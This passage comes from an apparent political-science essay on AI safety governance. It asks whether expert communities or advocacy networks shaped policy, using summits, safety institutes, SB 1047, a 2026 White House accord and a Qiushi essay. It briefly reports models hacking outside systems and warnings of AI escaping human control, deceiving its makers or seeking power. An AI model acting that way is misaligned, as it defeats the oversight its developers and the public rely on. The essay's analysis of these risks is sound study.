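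La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported that the summit should cost nearly six million francs and that sponsors are to have no influence. Civil society groups can take part in preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", so campaigners have a published way to participate several months ahead, which is unusual. Contributors to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) wanted Switzerland to use its reputation for neutrality and to concentrate on practical governance, auditable infrastructure and tools that remain useful after the summit. Earlier consultations have not centred on catastrophe, but auditable systems are easier to test for dangerous behaviour, so this agenda partly overlaps with that of AI safety campaigners.

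Business and India, the previous host, will also influence the Geneva summit. The association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, is preparing a large side event and a Swiss action plan for AI, according to its announcement, *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reports that in October the Swiss president called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to AI's benefits. Britain also holds the G20 presidency in 2027, so advocates will have to divide their few staff between the two.

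Parmelin had announced Geneva's candidacy in New Delhi, where he said Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, Swissinfo reported. Of the six countries that have hosted a summit in the series or are due to, only the Emirates is listed among the first signatories of the September call.

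## Advocacy network or epistemic community: testing both on the record

A prime minister who warns about losing control of AI may have taken the idea from a campaigner, a scientist or a company, and a summit declaration seldom shows which. Haas would look for recognised experts whom uncertain officials had consulted, while Keck and Sikkink would look for activists pressing a reluctant target. AI safety has many experts and many activists, and some people are both, so the test is which of them influenced a government on a particular occasion.

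### Two studies of the experts

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field recruits people and decides what counts as knowledge. They examined online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. They give the hypothetical example of a student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and spends spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

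Prize competitions illustrate how the community handles doubt. In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI. Few advocacy groups have offered money for arguments against their own cause. The fund collapsed within two months, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

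Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other groups, such as the AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms, and therefore could not show whether those groups behave differently. They also did not trace any government decision to the community.

Ahmed and her co-authors use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas does. They mean a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, whereas Haas also requires recognised expertise and a claim to authority on policy. Ahmed's research draws on science and technology studies, according to her biography at the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Scholars in that tradition study how groups come to accept something as known, whether their members are amateurs or physicists. A forum that anyone may join therefore counts as part of the community for Ahmed but would hardly count for Haas. Her findings are good evidence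 that AI safety has shared values and its own tests of validity, but much weaker evidence that officials defer to it.

In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Daniel Kalish (2025) used epistemic community theory to explain why the field had not gained lasting influence over policy in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. He found that it had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community, but that competition between great powers sidelined it. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political division and pressure to deregulate later prevailed. The Chinese state supported principles for AI ethics and gave experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

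This is plausible and consistent with Haas, who accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can do. But both of Kalish's cases are great powers, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of rivalry from other factors that might defeat experts. Britain or Japan, which built institutes and kept them, would have been a useful third case. Kalish also describes the field as a "transnational coalition of researchers, scientists, and advocates", which combines groups Haas wanted to keep separate. The period he studies ends just before the events that test his argument most severely.

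### The official channel

Governments have provided, or at least tolerated, three main ways for the experts to be heard. The most formal is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley requested and Bengio chairs. About a hundred specialists contribute, and some thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

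The writers summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. They make no policy recommendations. The nominees comment on drafts, but the independent writers decide the final text. By contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line in the reports of the climate panel that von der Leyen and Sunak cited as a model.

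The writers also report disagreement instead of settling it by vote. They record that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. A campaigner would normally leave out the first group. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and drops several subjects that the first edition covered, including bias, privacy and environmental damage. Critics who think that AI safety draws attention away from present harms could fairly cite this as an example.

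The report thus closely resembles the work of the experts Haas describes, except that it lacks a policy programme. Bengio offers one elsewhere, in his own name, for instance by supporting the Red Lines campaign.

The practical work is done by AI safety institutes, which Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States joined into an international network in November 2024. Several members have tested the same model in parallel and compared results, because small differences in how a tester asks questions can change a model's score.

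In 2025 much of this system dropped "safety" from its names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names reflect the politics of the year, but "measurement" and "evaluation" also accurately describe what the staff had been doing.

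China does not belong to this network, so scientists created their own channel. Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have been among the conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the participants agreed on behaviours that no AI system should be allowed, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its makers. In their statement, they cited as a precedent the scientists who had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

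### Who got in, and how

The evidence from 2023 on the source of access favours Haas. British officials who lacked expertise recruited Bengio, Christiano and Krueger to the Taskforce, and governments then nominated people to advise on Bengio's report. Organised campaigning came mostly afterwards. PauseAI held its first protest a few weeks after ministers announced the Taskforce, and ControlAI did not begin briefing members of Parliament until the institute was a year old.

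The epistemic community model fits less well than the dates suggest. Sunak also listened to the heads of three AI companies, who knew a great deal but had billions of dollars at stake. Britain wanted a subject to lead on, so ministers may have assembled experts partly to support a decision they had already made.

Since about 2025, most new access has come through the kind of advocacy Keck and Sikkink describe, such as ControlAI's briefings and PauseAI's letter to Google. Officials who need advice can already ask institutes, so campaigners now spend most of their effort on legislators who have not asked for advice.

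### Do the experts agree?

AI researchers do not agree on the causes of the danger. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but the first two signed the extinction statement while LeCun dismisses the fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found a median estimate of 5 per cent for an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. People with strong views may have been more willing to respond, but a profession united on either side would not have produced those figures.

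Researchers also disagree about what the field is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety research. They observe that many people in the field talk as though only catastrophes from future systems counted. On the simple view, a researcher who removes bias from a hiring system works in AI safety, and the community Ahmed described is only one part of the field.

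Haas expected that when experts split, politicians would be free to decide on political grounds, and California is a good example. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed it, as did much of the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked Li, Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead an expert group on frontier AI. The group reported in June 2025, and in September Newsom signed a milder law that drew on its work.

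Expert consensus may explain the bill's success, which came after a leading opponent had helped write the evidence for it. But legislators had also removed the provisions that companies most disliked, and advocates had kept attention on the issue between the two bills, which a report could not have done.

Elsewhere, disagreement among experts did surprisingly little harm. Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the signatories in 2023 even though well-known researchers were contradicting them in the newspapers. Governments that cite the experts who suit them behave like Keck and Sikkink's advocates, so the network account does better on this prediction.

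### Would anyone withdraw?

Haas expected experts to withdraw their advice when the evidence went against it. There is no clear case of this in AI safety, though there have been few fair tests. In early 2024, researchers at RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts rated the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. People in AI safety kept recommending biological thresholds, arguing that later models would be more capable.

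They may have been right, since in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give a novice serious help. But the episode also shows why Haas's test is hard to apply. A whale count either supports a catch limit or undermines it, whereas almost no result from a current model can disprove a claim about future ones. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether people who stand by such a claim are forecasting soundly or refusing to give up.

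The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the two organisations that made up the field in 2014, did the opposite of what Haas expected of disappointed experts. In January 2024 it announced that its technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it shifted its effort to advocacy, trying to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI. However, the failure of its research did not contradict its causal belief, since it had always argued that the problem was extremely hard.

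The community also sets its own tests of validity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, leaving behind academia's drawbacks but also some of its strengths. Forum comments can be quicker and harsher than peer review, but the commenters mostly share the writer's starting assumptions. The evidence here slightly favours the network account, though the Future Fund's prize supports the epistemic community account.

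### Working under a hostile government

When Washington turned against regulation in 2025, the advocacy network and the epistemic community both behaved much as their theorists would expect. The head of the American AI safety institute left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Its staff kept testing models, and in July the administration told them in its AI plan to look for national security risks. The institution that the experts had built survived the loss of its political sponsors, which is the outcome Adler and Haas emphasised.

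Scientific contacts with China were similarly durable. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the two governments had stopped coordinating on regulation, standards and enforcement, while joint research, risk assessment and work on a shared vocabulary had intensified. But the scientific work lost official weight, as the United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report after supporting the previous one.

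Campaigners responded by going to the UN, state legislatures and eventually court. So each theory describes its own group well, and neither fits the record better than the other.

### Washington's accord

The White House is the hardest case for both theories because it had rejected both the experts and the campaigners. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Yet on 29 September 2026 he gathered industry heads to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed.

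The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and nobody can enforce it. At the occasion, the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, much as he had in his Paris speech (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

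Five things could have produced it. The entries below are inferences from the sequence of events, because no public account appears to identify who drafted the text.

| Possible cause | What it would explain | What it would leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| **AI incidents** | Why the White House acted that month | Why it chose a voluntary pact |
| **Expert advice** | Why the remedy was outside evaluation and auditing | Why officials took up in 2026 what experts had recommended since 2023 |
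| **Network pressure** | Why the president wanted a public ceremony | Why he refused nearly everything campaigners asked for |
| **Company interests** | Why the companies police themselves and face no limit on training | Why they accepted outsiders at all |
| **Rivalry with China** | Why nobody agreed to slow down | Why there was any accord |

The incidents are the strongest candidate explanation for the accord. Basu treats it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. The same administration had ignored years of arguments that such failures would happen. This is consistent with Haas's view that shocks lead officials to consult experts.

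But there is little sign that the president consulted experts. If they had persuaded him, he would probably have changed what he said about the danger before he acted. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he instead spent September denouncing efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". He then presided over a safety pact. *The Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 1999) calls this kind of move a tactical concession, in which a government gives its critics something minor in the hope that they will go away. Such concessions can have larger consequences than a government expects, as Argentina's generals learned.

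The most effective pressure came from insiders. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Coxon's post had 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who stayed, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Keck and Sikkink would call this testimony, and it reached far more people than any expert report. But Coxon's testimony carried weight only because he was an expert, so the case does not separate the two accounts neatly.

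Company interests probably explain the accord's form. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. A one-page promise would reassure investors at little cost. Amodei signed but called it only a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility, as though the matter were closed.

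Rivalry with China set the outer limit, much as Kalish would predict. Days earlier Trump had met Xi Jinping in Washington. He said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and afterwards that he still meant to outpace China. The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Rivalry therefore ruled out a slowdown but not all cooperation, and Kalish's argument needs to allow for that.

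The accord would almost certainly not have happened that month without the incidents. Experts writing about frontier regulation in 2023 had made the idea of outside evaluators familiar. Without them, the incidents would still have required some response, but it might not have included such evaluators. The campaigners' contribution is the hardest to identify. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If the auditors publish their findings, campaigners will be able to use them to hold the companies to account.

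### The warning in *Qiushi*

Campaigners could not organise in Beijing as ControlAI did at Westminster, so China is a useful place to look for the influence of experts alone. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even endanger human survival.

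*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this passage the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also cautions that some people may read the passage as the journal's own opinion. The journal's website ran that part of the essay again eleven days later, so the journal evidently did not consider it a mistake.

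The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gave more space to forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and foreign export controls, and did not call for a slowdown. The essay recommends that governments begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would make loss of control one of the last subjects they took up.

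Qing Yuan's main safety recommendation repeats, almost word for word, a passage from what Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July. In the translation given by ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi said China must attend to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and always keep AI under human control. The sentence about human survival does not come from that passage.

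That sentence looks more like the work of AI safety researchers. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the unusual phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and researchers on superintelligence have used it ever since. The reference to goals that diverge from human intentions describes the alignment problem. This evidence is not proof, because the Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and Qing Yuan named no foreign scientist.

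There were several routes by which it could have reached Beijing:

- **Chinese scientists.** Yao, Zhang and the governance scholar Xue Lan joined Bengio and Hinton among the 25 writers of *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024 and Tsinghua University (清华大学, 2024) translated in full. Xue also leads an expert committee that advises the government on AI.
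- **International meetings.** The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety institute to a small group of scientists who were worried by the late 2010s. It argues that Bletchley and the extinction statement, in which prominent Chinese figures took part, made the subject respectable.
- **State media.** On 15 July, two days before Xi spoke, Zhang (张, 2026), a reporter for the official news agency Xinhua, relayed Hinton's warning that people must make sure AI does not turn on them. In September *Global Times* repeated a report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, as a translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, records.
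- **Foreign advocates.** In late October Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society and co-founded AI Safety Connect, spoke at a forum in Xiong'an. The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Shanghai news site, interviewed him under a headline asking what people should do if AI had a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity.

Miailhe's visit, three weeks before the essay, probably came too late to matter much. The Chinese scientists are more likely to have influenced it, since they had been making the argument for years, held official posts and could make it in Chinese to people who knew them. The Carnegie Endowment calls the founders of the Chinese institute "policy entrepreneurs" with international connections, which is close to Keck and Sikkink's phrase for the people who build networks. But they worked by persuading colleagues in government, and nobody seems to have shamed or threatened anyone.

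Direct foreign appeals fared badly. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Lee notes, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a Cold War playbook. That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces manipulating public opinion. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes officials as confident that, if an AI went rogue, the state could cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Lee thinks the small community worried about frontier risk has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

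Two months after the foreign request was rejected, a Party journal printed the foreign claim. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, suggests why China could accept the claim while rejecting the request. He argues that Chinese leaders came to take climate change seriously in the late 2000s because they saw it as China's own problem, and that AI safety will have to become a domestic priority in the same way. If so, Western campaigners who press Beijing may hold the idea back by making it look American.

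Diplomacy is the main rival explanation for the essay's timing. It appeared three days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and the day after that meeting Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Editors who wanted to prepare Party members for an agreement would have had good reason to explain why AI was dangerous. Experts could still have supplied the content, but state interest would explain why the editors printed it that week.

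### Experts for the claims, advocates for the pressure

One possible answer is that the two groups do different jobs. Experts work out what the danger is and make it credible, and advocates then make politicians pay attention. The history of the red lines fits this account well. In March 2024 scientists meeting in Beijing drew up a list of forbidden behaviours, and eighteen months later the Global Call for AI Red Lines took up several of them. Russell had a part in both the Beijing list and the Global Call.

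The mixed view has two weaknesses. First, the same people do both jobs. Bengio, Russell and Krueger have all assessed the evidence and campaigned on it, so an official who hears from Bengio cannot separate his role as chair of a neutral report from his support for a treaty. Second, although this overlap may make him more persuasive for now, the experts Haas describes draw their authority from being willing to change their advice, and a public campaign makes that harder.

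One objection to the mixed view is that it can fit almost any outcome. To be testable, it needs to make a stronger claim, namely that governments adopt serious rules on frontier AI only where credible experts and organised pressure are both present. California supports this version, since advocates' pressure ended in a veto when experts were divided and in a law when there was an agreed expert report. The European Union also had both, though the release of ChatGPT and a parliament that wanted to regulate may also have contributed to its rules.

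The British Taskforce is not a counterexample to that stronger version, because it gave the government no power over any company. So far, experts alone have been enough to get institutes, reports and statements of concern, but binding rules have needed something more. The expert account therefore explains more of what governments have set up, while the network account explains more of the fight over binding rules for companies, which advocates have mostly not yet won.

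Several kinds of evidence would count against the mixed view:

- Officials' papers might show that companies wrote the rules for their own reasons and that ministers added the scientists' names afterwards.
- Bengio's panel might conclude that loss of control was very unlikely, and governments might go on tightening the rules under public pressure regardless. Expert claims would then have been a decoration.
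- A country might impose binding limits straight after an accident, with no prior campaign and no expert proposal to copy.
- A government might bind its developers on expert advice alone, without any organised pressure.

China could provide the last of these. Beijing already requires companies to register many AI services and screen their output, so it could add tests for loss of control without waiting for a campaign. If it did so on the advice of Xue's committee, organised pressure would turn out to be necessary in democracies but not everywhere.
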